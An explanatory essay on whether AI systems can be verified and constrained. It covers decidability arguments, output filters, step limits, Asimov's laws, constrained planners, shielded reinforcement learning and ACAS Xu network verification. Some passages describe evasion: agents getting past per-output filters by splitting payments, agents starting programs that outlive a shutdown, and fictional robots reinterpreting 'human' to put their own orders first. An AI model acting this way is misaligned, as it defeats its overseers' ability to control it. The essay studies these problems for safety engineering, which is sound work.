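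When programs are combined, harmlessness is harder to preserve than the property of finishing, because two harmless programs can be dangerous together. For example, a program that reads private files and a program that posts text online may each be harmless, but a machine that combines them could publish somebody's medical records.

If a network always finishes, a designer can in principle check it by trying every input. An input with *L* binary digits has 2^*L* possible values. With 100 digits, a computer that tried a billion inputs a second would need about 40 trillion years. Melo and colleagues suggest dividing the inputs into regions where the network behaves in a simple way and checking each region as a whole. This is faster, but the number of regions can also be very large.

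They propose an output filter as an easier alternative. The machine runs the judge on each output and replaces any rejected output with a default that the judge accepts. For instance, if a network is supposed to give the probability that a picture shows a cat, the filter can replace an answer of 1.3 with 1. The designer can then guarantee, without examining the network, that the judge accepts every output. The filter takes extra computing time and may make the machine less useful. It also works only if the network finishes running, because otherwise the judge has no output to check.

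### The loop around the model

A language model writes one short piece of text at a time. Each piece takes a fixed amount of calculation, but the model may never produce the marker that ends its reply. Developers therefore stop it after a set number of pieces.

Developers turn a model into an agent by running it repeatedly inside an outer loop. The limit on each reply does not limit how many times this loop runs. Melo and colleagues point out that an agent may therefore never stop, even though the model inside it always does.

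The loop also weakens the filter, because the judge checks each output separately. If the judge accepts any payment under $100, an agent can spend $99,000 by making a thousand payments of $99. To prevent this, the designer needs a judge that checks the whole series of outputs.

Melo and colleagues propose limiting the number of steps the whole agent can take. After that it must enter a final state, or a small set of final states, that no input can make it leave. They suggest that an agent could also learn to stop if continuing became more and more costly. In one version, the agent's payoff in state *s* at time *t* is

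*U*(*t*, *s*) = *R*(*s*) − *α* × *e*^(*βt*)

where *R*(*s*) is the reward for reaching the state and the rest is a cost that grows with time. If the highest possible reward is 100, *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.1 per minute, the cost exceeds any reward after about 46 minutes.

A step counter outside the model gives a stronger guarantee than a rising penalty because it works whatever the agent has learned. The penalty stops only an agent that tries to maximize this payoff, so it relies on the machine pursuing the objective its designer specified, which is what Melo and colleagues set out to establish. Even a counter may not be enough if the agent can start other programs, because they could keep running after the agent stops.

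Melo and colleagues say that forcing a machine to stop makes its alignment decidable, but that the machine may still be misaligned and checking it may still require too much computation. They recommend keeping the number of possibilities near 2^80 instead of 2^1,000,000, with around 32 final states for specialists to examine individually. A computer that checked a billion possibilities a second would still take 38 million years to check 2^80, so designers would need either enormous computing power or a proof that covers many possibilities at once.

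### Turing's Manchester program

Knowing that a machine is finite does little to help an observer predict it. Turing gave an example in 1950, a program he had set up on the Manchester computer using only 1,000 units of storage. When given a sixteen-digit number, the program replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict its response to a number they had not tried.

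There are 10^16 sixteen-digit inputs, counting those that begin with zeros. Trying them all at two seconds each would take about 630 million years. An observer could try only about one in 630,000 of them in a thousand years, which Turing mentioned as a reasonable time to study a machine.

The observer faces obstacles besides a lack of data. If each unit of storage is a binary digit, at most 2^1,000 programs of this size exist, or about 10^301. About twenty replies could in principle rule out nearly all of them, but the observer would have to search through them all to find those that fit. The remaining programs could include one that differs from the others on a single number, and the observer would discover the difference only by trying that number.

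A designer who has the program can predict any single reply by running a copy. To be sure that the program never gives a forbidden reply, the designer must either analyze the program or try every input. If modern computers could calculate a billion replies a second, they would need about 116 days to try every 16-digit input and more than three billion years to try every 26-digit input.

The question about Turing's program was *intractable* in 1950, which is different from being undecidable. Faster computers may have made it practical to answer since then, and a better method of analysis could have done the same. The halting problem for programs with unlimited memory is undecidable, so no increase in speed will produce a checker that is right in every case.

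### Results from 2026

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* is partly a reply to Melo and colleagues. It argues that even fully checking one finite machine would not be enough, because a general AI that modifies itself needs a guarantee that covers every finite form it might take next. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can determine, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it is true of all finite systems.

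The proof again uses the halting problem. For any program, one can write a logical statement that describes its run from the starting position, through each step, to the point where it stops. Some finite system satisfies this statement if and only if the program stops. Anyone who could determine whether an arbitrary statement holds in all finite systems could therefore determine whether the program stops, by checking whether the negation of this statement holds in all of them.

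The result matters only if the AI can keep getting more memory. On a fixed computer, a program that rewrites itself is still one finite machine, because its current code is part of the machine's state and rewriting it only moves the machine to another state. Checking every state may take far too much computation, but the question is still decidable. A designer who prevents the agent from acquiring more hardware avoids this form of undecidability.

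The paper also proves that no algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying system that is currently safe, whether it will still be safe after its next change. It argues that having a second AI supervise the first doesn't help, because a supervisor capable of auditing a general AI would itself be a general AI and need its own supervisor.

Both arguments apply to a checker that must judge every change correctly. A designer can instead block any change that comes without a proof of safety. Checking a finished proof is routine even when finding one is hard, so the supervisor can be much simpler than the AI. The system will block some safe improvements, including any that cannot be proved safe in the chosen logic. The paper describes such methods as sacrificing generality, speed or exactness.

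In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues argue from the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems that perfect alignment is impossible for sufficiently general AI. Like Alfonseca and colleagues, they assume such an AI would be universal, meaning it could run any program. They propose using many agents with partly different goals, so that no single agent can dominate.

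To explore this idea, the researchers had language models debate ten ethical topics and analyzed 1,029 comments. In one group, a human challenged commercial models. In the other, two openly available models had instructions to provoke the rest. Opinions shifted more often in the second group, and they interpreted this diversity as a source of resilience.

The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion because the two groups faced different challengers, and the researchers measured opinions and tone, not whether some agents could stop another from doing harm. Agents with different goals may also benefit from cooperating against people, as Calvano and colleagues' competing sellers did at their customers' expense.

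## Asimov's three laws and the attempts to build them

The containment proof takes for granted that somebody has defined harm precisely. The most famous rules for machines forbid harm without defining it. Isaac Asimov, an American science-fiction writer, devised the three laws of robotics in 1940 with his editor, John W. Campbell, and they first appeared together in his 1942 story "Runaround". In slightly different words, they are:

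1. A robot must not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey orders from human beings, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless doing so would break the First or Second Law.

Asimov's three laws are ranked, and the higher one applies when two conflict. A robot must refuse an order to hit somebody, but must obey an order that will destroy it.

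Asimov was tired of stories in which robots turn on their creators, and wanted to write about robots as products that engineers had designed. He also needed the laws to supply him with plots, and was relieved to find enough ambiguity in their 61 words for new stories. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) treats the stories as a long thought experiment about whether such rules could reliably control a machine. The stories are biased evidence, because a robot that obeyed the laws without trouble would have given Asimov little to write about, but they show in detail how such rules can fail.

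### A rule about results

The First Law forbids a result, harm to a human, rather than a particular action, and the same action can cause harm in one situation and prevent it in another. A machine can obey a rule like "never pull the third lever" without knowing what the lever does. To obey the First Law, a robot has to recognize people, predict what each available action would do to them, and judge which of those effects count as harm. The second half of the law also requires it to predict what will happen if it does nothing.

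Winfield (2014) argues in *Robots with Internal Models* that autonomous robots may never be safe or ethical without an internal model, a simulation of themselves and their surroundings in which they can test actions before taking them. Asimov gave his robots "positronic brains" and did not have to explain how they predicted what their actions would do.

A robot that predicts badly can do harm even while doing its best to obey the First Law. In one of the stories Clarke discusses, someone tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another to serve the milk, and the drinker dies of poison. Neither robot knew enough to refuse. One of Asimov's characters complains that the First Law covers only the harm a robot knows about. A designer therefore cannot get a stronger guarantee from the law than the robot's predictions allow.

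### The robot that ran in circles

In "Runaround", two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which their life-support system needs. Something near the selenium pool could damage Speedy. The men gave the order casually, so the Second Law acts on him only weakly, and his makers strengthened the Third Law because he was expensive to build. The men find him running in a huge circle around the pool.

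This should not happen under the laws as written, because the Second Law outranks the Third and Speedy should fetch the selenium even if it destroys him. But in the story each law acts like a force, and the robot follows the sum of the forces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the order pulls Speedy toward the pool with a strength of 5 at any distance, and the danger pushes him away with a strength of 100/*r* when he is *r* meters from it. At 50 meters the push is 2, so he moves closer. At 10 meters the push is 10, so he retreats. The forces balance when

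100/*r* = 5

which gives *r* = 20. Every point 20 meters from the pool satisfies this, and together these points form a circle. An order ten times as emphatic would have moved the balance to 2 meters, perhaps close enough to collect the selenium.

The men try putting a damaging acid in Speedy's path, but he only moves to a new point of balance. Then one of them walks out into the dangerous heat, and Speedy comes to rescue him because the First Law outweighs the other two. The men needed the selenium to survive, so the First Law could have sent Speedy to the pool from the start, but evidently he had not connected the errand with any danger to them.

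A strict ranking would have prevented the circling, but a strictly ranked robot would also let itself be destroyed to carry out even a casual order. Ranking doesn't prevent every deadlock either. Clarke points out that a robot can get stuck within a single law, for instance when two people are in equal danger or give contradictory orders. In Asimov's later novels, a robot in this position picks one option at random and sticks to it, which resolves the deadlock by making the robot deliberately unpredictable.

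### A law whose meaning changes

Speedy's makers changed the strength of a law. In the 1974 story ". . . That Thou Art Mindful of Him", the laws keep their wording and strength, but the robots learn a new meaning for one of the words.

A manufacturer wants to introduce its robots on Earth. Its earlier models worked in space, mostly among trained scientists and engineers. On Earth anyone could give a robot orders, including children and criminals, and the Second Law would require the robot to obey them all. So the company builds the George series, robots that start by obeying everybody and gradually learn whose orders they should follow.

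Two of these robots, George Nine and George Ten, discuss the problem. They agree that a robot should obey an educated, principled and rational person over an ignorant and irrational one, and that physical differences such as skin color or disability are irrelevant. Since the Georges are themselves educated, principled and rational, and differ from people only physically, they conclude that they are human beings in the sense that matters, and that their own orders should come before those of ordinary people.

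Nobody has edited the Second Law, which a programmer might write as

if *human*(*x*) and *x* orders *a*, then do *a*

The conversation changes the test called *human*, which is part of what the robots have learned, so inspecting this line would not reveal the change. Turing distinguished a learning machine's permanent rules from the temporary ones that learning changes. Here a permanent rule depends on a temporary one, so the robots' behavior under it can change completely.

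Clarke notes that a manufacturer could also deliberately define human beings by skin color, height or accent, and its robots could then harm everyone else without breaking the First Law. Fixing a good definition in advance would prevent both problems, but the company in the story needed robots that could learn whom to obey, because robots that obeyed everybody were no use to it on Earth.

### The First Law as a condition on plans

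Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, tried to state part of the First Law precisely enough for a program to follow. They were thinking of software agents as well as robots. In one of their examples, a user tells a program to bring disk use below 90%, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable files.

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, worked with planners, which are programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. Their planner does not have to understand harm in general. Instead, the user gives it a list of conditions that it must not disturb. For the disk, the condition could be that every item either exists as a file or has a copy on tape. A plan of *n* actions satisfies *dont-disturb*(*C*) if

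whenever *W*_0 ⊨ *Cθ*, also *W_j* ⊨ *Cθ* for every *j* from 1 to *n*

Here *W*_0 describes the world at the start, *W_j* describes it after action *j*, *θ* fills in particular objects such as file names, and ⊨ means "implies". In words, anything that met the condition at the start must still meet it after every action.

The planner does not have to correct existing violations. If other users can already read a file that should be private, for example, it may leave the file alone. A planner that does nothing therefore satisfies all the user's conditions, so they can never contradict one another. For ordinary rules that require something to be true, no general procedure can check whether a set of them is consistent.

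Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares the action's effects with every condition. If it finds a conflict, it has four options:

- *Disavow*: the effect was already true at the start, so the action does no new damage.
- *Confront*: the action has this effect only in certain circumstances, so the planner makes sure that they do not arise.
- *Evade*: the planner makes another part of the condition true, so that the effect no longer violates it.
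- *Refuse*: the planner gives up the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

If the planner considers deleting a file called paper.tex, it cannot disavow the deletion, because the file existed at the start, or confront it, because deleting a file always removes it. It must therefore copy the file to tape first or leave it in place. If the only way to free enough space is to destroy valuable files, the planner must disobey the user.

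Each check takes time proportional to *e* × *c*, where *e* is the number of effects and *c* is the length of the condition. Checking five effects against a four-part condition takes about 20 comparisons, and a thousand such conditions take about 20,000, which is very little work for a computer. Finding a plan can be much harder. The conditions rule out some actions, which may shorten the search, but they can also make the planner search much deeper or even run forever.

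Weld and Etzioni also defined a weaker condition, *restore*, for tasks such as recompressing a file after reading it. This condition has to hold only when the plan is finished, and the user's goal takes priority over it. The planner therefore follows a ranked list like Asimov's, with safety first, then orders, then tidiness.

The planner's guarantee holds only if the planner has complete and correct information about the starting state, nothing else changes the world, and every action has exactly the effects the planner expects. If a colleague erases the backup tape, the user can lose a file even though the planner never violated a condition. The list of conditions may also be incomplete. In another of Weld and Etzioni's examples, a robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. To prevent this, someone would have had to think of oil slicks beforehand or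 write a condition broad enough to cover them.

This covers only the first half of the First Law. Weld and Etzioni also considered having the agent prevent violations by other people, but saw several problems. The agent wouldn't know what those people were trying to do, so it might undo their work. They also thought users would find the interference extremely annoying. And an agent with incomplete information might refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers it could prevent.

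### A robot that keeps others out of a hole

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a small wheeled robot designed to prevent harm and called it A, after Asimov. The robot drove across a 220 by 180 centimeter arena toward a goal on the far side of a "hole", a 60-centimeter square that existed only in software. A second robot, H, represented a human. H could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole, and drove straight toward it.

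A simulator on a laptop predicted twice a second what would happen over the next ten seconds if A went to each of about 30 places. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds in half a second, just enough for 30 predictions.

The researchers explained A's rule with a simplified example that has only four actions. They rated danger from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal:

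| The robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Go ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that leaves the human in the least danger. Here it moves ahead and to the right, and bumps into the human before the human reaches the hole. The robot does a small harm to prevent a larger one, so it follows the second half of the First Law at the expense of the first half. The researchers' danger ratings determine which harm counts as worse. If they had rated a collision at 10, every action would have been equally bad for the human, and the robot would have stayed out of the way.

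In the real trials, A did not have to hit H, because H swerved when A came close. A avoided the hole in every run when it was alone. When H was in danger, A rescued H in every run and then went on to its own goal.

The researchers then added another robot, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. Winfield (2014) reports in *On internal models, part 2* that in 33 runs, A rescued one robot 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. A had enough time to rescue one, but the videos showed it starting toward one robot, detecting danger to the other, and turning back, until it was too late to save either. A's controller kept no record of its earlier choices and repeated the whole calculation every half-second, so nothing made it finish a rescue it had begun.

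A does not learn, and the researchers knew its rule completely. They still could not have predicted how a particular run would end, because the outcome depended on tiny differences in where and when the robots started. After 33 runs, they could predict only that A would lose both robots about 42% of the time under these conditions.

A rule that made A finish one rescue before starting another would probably have saved at least one robot in most runs. The researchers deliberately left out any rule for choosing between H and H2. They thought ethicists rather than engineers should choose such a rule, and they wanted to test A on an evenly balanced dilemma.

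A's perfect record with one robot also depended on simplified conditions. An external system tracked the robots, and the researchers had programmed in the hole's position. A predicted that H would continue in a straight line at the same speed, which was nearly true, and recalculated often enough to correct small errors. People are harder to predict than H, and most dangers are not mapped in advance. Winfield and colleagues claimed no more than a proof of principle, but Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only one other project that had given real robots even limited moral principles.

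### Objections to the laws

Most of Clarke's objections concern words a robot would have to interpret. In one story, a robot obeys an order to pull a bar toward itself "firmly". It is much stronger than a person, so it bends the bar and ruins the controls. In another, a mind-reading robot decides that hurt feelings count as harm, so it tells people whatever they want to hear. The laws also do not specify how to compare a likely small injury to one person with an unlikely serious injury to another.

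Changing the laws can create new problems. In "Little Lost Robot", robots keep rescuing people from harmless doses of radiation, so officials commission robots whose First Law lacks the clause about inaction. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time. Dropping the weight would therefore not count as injuring anyone, but once the weight was falling, the robot would have no duty to catch it.

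Clarke also lists extra laws that Asimov's world seems to need, such as one that forbids robots from building other robots that lack the laws. Each addition complicates the list and creates new ways for the laws to conflict. He concludes that no set of rules can reliably constrain robots. But most of the failures he describes involve rules about harm, orders or human beings. Those failures are not evidence against a rule such as "Never move faster than walking pace".

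The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson argues in *Asimov's “Three Laws of Robotics” and Machine Metaethics* that the laws are an unsatisfactory basis for machine ethics, whatever the moral status of the machine. She would start with a program that gives people ethical advice. This would tightly constrain the machine's actions, since it could do harm only through somebody who took the advice. Anderson and Anderson (2011) later wrote, in *The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*, that people who first hear about machine ethics often think Asimov has already supplied an ideal set of rules.

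Other critics doubt that robots can recognize people well enough to apply the laws. *Beyond Asimov*, from Robin Murphy's rescue-robot group CRASAR, describes a researcher who told the press that a robot obeyed the First Law because it could avoid people. The robot was actually avoiding sources of heat, so it would presumably have avoided a radiator too, and might have driven into somebody whose clothes hid their body heat.

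Murphy and David Woods of Ohio State University also object that the laws make the robot responsible for safety. Legally a robot is a product, so its maker or owner is responsible for the harm it does. They would replace the First Law with a rule that people may not deploy a robot unless it and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards. Their rule doesn't require a machine to understand harm, but people still have to find out what the robot might do.

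Alfonseca and colleagues find three flawed assumptions in the laws: that programmers are willing to build them into machines, that they are able to, and that the machines cannot get around them. The first is false, because armed military robots exist. Weld and Etzioni's planner and Winfield's robot suggest that programmers can implement parts of the First Law for small, well-described worlds, but neither implements anything close to the whole law.

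Asimov's stories cast doubt on the third assumption. Besides the Georges, he imagined robots who worked out a "zeroth" law that put humanity above any individual, although nobody had programmed it into them. Whether a real machine could do something similar depends on where its designer puts the rule. The Georges could change the meaning of "human" because they were supposed to learn it, but reasoning would not have let them exceed a speed limit enforced by a separate component they could not alter.

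### What a ranked list is still good for

A list of rules can narrow a robot's behavior without fully determining it. Suppose a robot has 30 possible moves, of which the First Law rules out 20 and its orders rule out another six. If the robot recognizes people and predicts results correctly, its designer knows it will not make any of those 26 moves, but does not know which of the remaining four it will choose. When A had two robots to rescue, its rule required it to help but did not specify which one, and the 14 failures show that narrowing the choice is sometimes not enough.

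People can also read a ranked list and find faults in it before anyone uses the machine. Winfield's rule is only a few lines long, and it ignores danger to the robot whenever the robot's choice affects the human's safety. The robot would drive into the hole, at a danger of 10 to itself, to reduce the danger to the human from 4 to 3. Asimov's ranking has the same consequence. An engineer who thinks this is a mistake can change the rule, whereas nobody could find a comparable fault by reading the weights of a neural network such as KataGo's. People can also look for faults in the constitutions that developers write for language models by reading them.

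Making a rule easy to change also makes it easy to corrupt. Researchers later programmed a robot to watch a person choosing a button and to wave its arms if the person moved toward the wrong one. They made the robot competitive by changing a single line of code, and aggressive by changing the same line in a different way.

Inspecting the list of laws also doesn't show how well the parts of the machine that recognize people and predict harm work. An inspection of the Georges' laws would have found nothing wrong when they decided that they were human.

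### Forbidding results and removing actions

A rule that forbids a result requires the machine to predict the results of its actions as it works. If a designer removes an action instead, the designer makes the prediction beforehand, and the machine cannot take that action even if its own predictions are wrong. Engineers have been able to do something like this since the 1960s with *guarded motion*, in which a person drives a robot but onboard software blocks dangerous moves, such as hitting an obstacle or going too fast. Enforcing a speed limit requires only a measurement of the robot's speed. Avoiding obstacles requires sensors to detect them, but the software does not have to distinguish people from furniture.

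Removing actions makes the machine less flexible. If Winfield and colleagues had forbidden their robot to touch people, it could not have gone ahead and right, the only one of the four actions in the table that kept the human from falling into the hole. A rule about results allowed the robot to collide with the human when that was the lesser harm. The designer could also put a fence around the hole, which would protect the human whatever the robot did, but only if somebody knew about the hole.

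No restriction can replace the second half of the First Law. A switched-off robot obeys every ban on actions and never enters a forbidden state, but it will let a person walk into a hole. A designer who wants a robot to rescue people has to give it a goal and enough freedom to pursue it, and then rely on the robot's predictions. Restrictions may be enough for machines that don't need to rescue anybody. The Georges advise their manufacturer to start with simple robot birds and insects that correct ecological problems, and say these won't need the three laws because they can do so little.

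## Aircraft collision avoidance and shielded learning

A shield blocks an action only in the states where it is dangerous, which the designer works out beforehand using a simplified model of the world. Banning the action outright would make the machine less useful, and forbidding only a result would mean relying on the machine's own predictions, as Asimov's engineers did.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, built shields for reinforcement learners, which are programs that learn from numerical rewards.

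### A shield for a water tank

One of their examples is a controller for a tank that holds up to 100 liters of hot water. Every second, the controller sets an inlet valve to open or closed. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 liters a second, and people draw off between 0 and 1. The energy needed to keep the water warm depends on the water level, but the designer doesn't know how. The learner has to discover which levels save energy, and the designer has to make sure it never empties or overfills the tank or wears out the valve while experimenting.

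The designer first states the safety rule in *temporal logic*, a notation for how things may change over time. G means "at every moment" and X means "one second later":

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)

The first line requires the level to stay between the limits. The other two require the valve to stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

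Next, the designer writes a simplified model of the surroundings, which here consists of the limits on the flows. The model doesn't predict how much water people will use, and it leaves out the heater because the rule doesn't depend on energy use. But it must allow for everything the real tank could do.

The rule and the model define a game between the controller, which sets the valve, and an imaginary opponent, who can pick any flows the model allows. The controller loses if it ever breaks the rule. The game has 602 states, each defined by the tank's water level and how recently the valve moved.

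To solve the game, the designer works backward from the states that break the rule. Suppose the tank holds 98 liters and the valve has to stay open for one more second. If 2 liters come in and nobody uses any, the level reaches 100, so this state is lost. With two seconds to go, 96 liters is lost for the same reason, and with three seconds to go, so is 94. The controller must therefore never open the valve at 94 liters. At 93 liters, the worst case is

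93 + 3 × 2 = 99

which the rule still allows. At the other end, closing the valve at 3 liters could empty the tank in three seconds, but closing it at 4 leaves at least 1 liter. The valve can then open again, and the level will fall no further, because at least as much water comes in as goes out.

The last step is to turn the solution into a filter, the shield, which tracks the state of the game and permits an action only if the controller can still avoid losing afterward, whatever the opponent does. For the tank, the shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 liters, and when the water is low it holds the valve open until the level reaches 4 liters. Between those limits, the learner can open or close the valve freely, as long as it keeps each position for three seconds.

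Like a shield, the output filter of Melo and colleagues replaces unacceptable outputs, but it checks each output separately. A shield also checks whether an action can lead to a violation later. This matters for the tank because opening the valve at 94 liters doesn't break a rule until three seconds later.

### What the shield guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the learner will never break the rule if the surroundings behave as the model allows. They also proved that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if nothing the learner did afterwards could guarantee that the rule would be kept in all surroundings that fit the model.

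Neither proof depends on how the learner works, so the same 602-state game would work for a learner with a small table of scores or one with millions of weights. The designer can't predict whether the learner will open the valve at 50 liters, but knows that it won't at 94. This is the clearest exception so far to the idea that a designer must examine all of an agent's reachable states, since here the designer only has to examine the states of a much smaller game.

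However, the guarantee holds only until the surroundings do something the model excludes. The proof counts such events as wins for the controller, which is only required to work in the surroundings the model describes. If a cracked pipe raises the outflow to 2 liters a second, the shield will still let the learner close the valve at 4 liters, and the tank will be empty two seconds later. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that a model is unavoidable whenever the safety of an action depends on the state of the surroundings.

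### Learning speed and reward

A shield might be expected to slow learning, because it takes options away. In most of the experiments it did the opposite:

| Task | Time to build the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9 × 9 grid with walls and bombs | 2 seconds | Learned faster and broke no rules |
| Robot in a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds | Broke no rules, and one shielded version was the only learner to find the best path |
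| Car driving around a block | 2 seconds | Learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end |
| *Seaquest*, a submarine video game | Not stated | Reached similar scores and broke neither safety rule |
| Water tank | Under 1 second | Reached the best policy much sooner than without a shield |

The shield speeds up learning in the grids partly because the learner can update its scores for several actions at once when one is blocked. The learner can submit a ranked list of three actions, and the shield carries out the first safe one. If all three are unsafe, the shield picks a fourth, and the learner updates its scores for all four.

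Small design choices also affected the results. In the larger grid, the learner found the best path only when it ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe ones. Without penalties, a learner may never learn that an action is unsafe, because the shield replaces the action with a safe one and the learner receives the safe action's reward. Even with penalties, the final policy can include unsafe actions, so the designer has to leave the shield on after training.

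These were small simulated tasks, and the researchers had precise models of both grids. In *Seaquest*, the learner's only input was the screen, but the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator. A real submarine would need reliable sensors for both.

### The ACAS Xu networks

In the tank example, the designer checks only the learner's surroundings. With ACAS Xu, a system under development to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding, researchers tried to check what the learner had learned.

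The system's designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of over 2 gigabytes. Certified aircraft computers have limited memory, so researchers trained 45 neural networks that imitate the table and together take up less than 3 megabytes. The networks do not change in flight, so they are frozen learners.

Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to either side, and "clear of conflict". The system selects one of the 45 networks based on the previous advice and how soon the aircraft will be at the same altitude.

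Each network has about 13,000 weights and 300 *ReLU nodes*. A ReLU node adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Once we fix which nodes output zero, the network reduces to linear formulas that standard methods can analyze quickly. But 300 nodes allow 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90.

A toy network with one input and two nodes shows how to check a network without trying every input. The input *x* lies between −1 and 1. One node passes on *x* if it is positive, the other passes on −*x* if that is positive, and the output is their sum. The designer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Each node can reach 1, so looking at them separately shows only that the output is at most 2. If the designer splits the problem at zero, only one node is active in each half, so two short calculations prove that the output is at most 1 for every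 input.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended a standard method for linear problems so that it splits on a node only when it has to. Splitting on about 10% of the nodes was often enough to settle all the others. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the method was used to check particular networks of fixed size.

They tested ten properties, some on a single network and others on nearly all of them, which made 171 checks in total. The property held in 130 checks and failed in 36, and the other five ran out of time. Five of the ten give an idea of the work involved:

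| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Held in 41, and 4 ran out of time | 4.6 days for the 41 proofs |
| If the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held in all | 7.8 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Held | 5.4 hours |
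| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed | 11.1 hours |

Of the 36 failures, 35 concerned a single property, which the researchers later decided the networks did not need to have. The remaining failure, in the last row, was a real discrepancy with the original table, which they planned to correct by retraining the network.

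The proofs cover inputs that nobody has tested, but some cover only a narrow range. The proof about an aircraft straight ahead applies at distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead. The property about strong turns covered almost every distance, angle and speed the network could receive, but the attempt to prove it ran out of time.

Katz and colleagues also acknowledged that rounding errors in their program could in principle make a result wrong. Checking the software that runs a network, including its rounding, is even harder. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general software-checking tools on this kind of code, and the percentage of problems they solved fell to single digits for whole networks.

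### Putting the networks in a moving aircraft

Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory, but a collision results from a series of advisories. "Strong right" may be the best advisory at one moment and still come too late. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore checked the networks together with the movement of the aircraft.

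They made the generous assumptions that the sensors were perfect, the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed, and the aircraft with the system followed all advice immediately. They defined a near-collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same altitude.

Bak and Tran worked backward, as the team that solved checkers did. They started with every possible near-collision and calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, then two, and so on. If they reached a point where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, they had found an encounter that began safely and ended in a near-collision. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the positions, headings and speeds before passing them to the networks. Their first attempt divided the near-collisions into 1,267,200 groups.

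The search usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute. The original networks also failed when these encounters were replayed without rounding. In one case, the system advised a slow aircraft to turn as soon as the other came into range, but the slow aircraft could not get out of the way in time. In another, the system turned an aircraft back into danger when it was already moving away from the other's path, and the two would not have come so close without the system.

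These failures are consistent with the earlier proofs. A network can give the required advice in every situation those proofs cover and still steer an aircraft into a collision. The properties were correct, but together they did not guarantee that the aircraft would avoid a collision, which is what a designer wants to know.

Ordinary testing would have missed many of the failures. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters. About one encounter in 88,000 ended in a near-collision when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and about one in 21 million when they started at different altitudes. In the same-altitude tests, the aircraft using the system was never flying faster than 452 feet per second in a near-collision, but the backward search found a near-collision at 882 feet per second.

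The researchers then looked for conditions under which the system would be safe. They proved that the version with rounding never allowed a near-collision if the aircraft with the system always flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes on a large server and covered 3.7 million cases. The original networks failed at 964 feet per second, just below that range. The guarantee is of little use for most drones because it only covers speeds close to the speed of sound.

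To use the proof, a designer would have to build the rounding into the real system, which would make the networks behave like a large table, usually with a small loss of performance. The proof also checks positions only once a second. If two aircraft fly straight at each other, each at 1,000 feet per second, they get 2,000 feet closer between checks. That is twice the width of the danger zone, so they could pass through it unnoticed. Bak and Tran note that they could extend the method to cover the time between checks.

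The unsafe encounters can also help designers find faults. In one, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision. At that moment, the direction of the other aircraft crossed the point where the network's input jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although these are the same direction. Bak and Tran suspect this jump caused the failure.

### How large a network people can verify

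Researchers compare their checking tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an objective test of how fast the tools are and how well they scale. The previous year's report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), lists 25 sets of problems, which still include ACAS Xu. The rules allowed at most six hours for each set, whereas Katz and colleagues needed 4.6 days for one property in 2017.

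The largest network that tools tried to verify in the 2025 competition was an image classifier with 138 million weights. Its inclusion doesn't mean the tools could prove much about it, and some of its problems involved changing only a single pixel of one picture. The competition also included two vision transformers, whose design is related to that of language models. The researchers kept these networks shallow and narrow, with 68,000 to 76,000 weights, to make them easier to check, and the networks classified only about 60% of pictures correctly.

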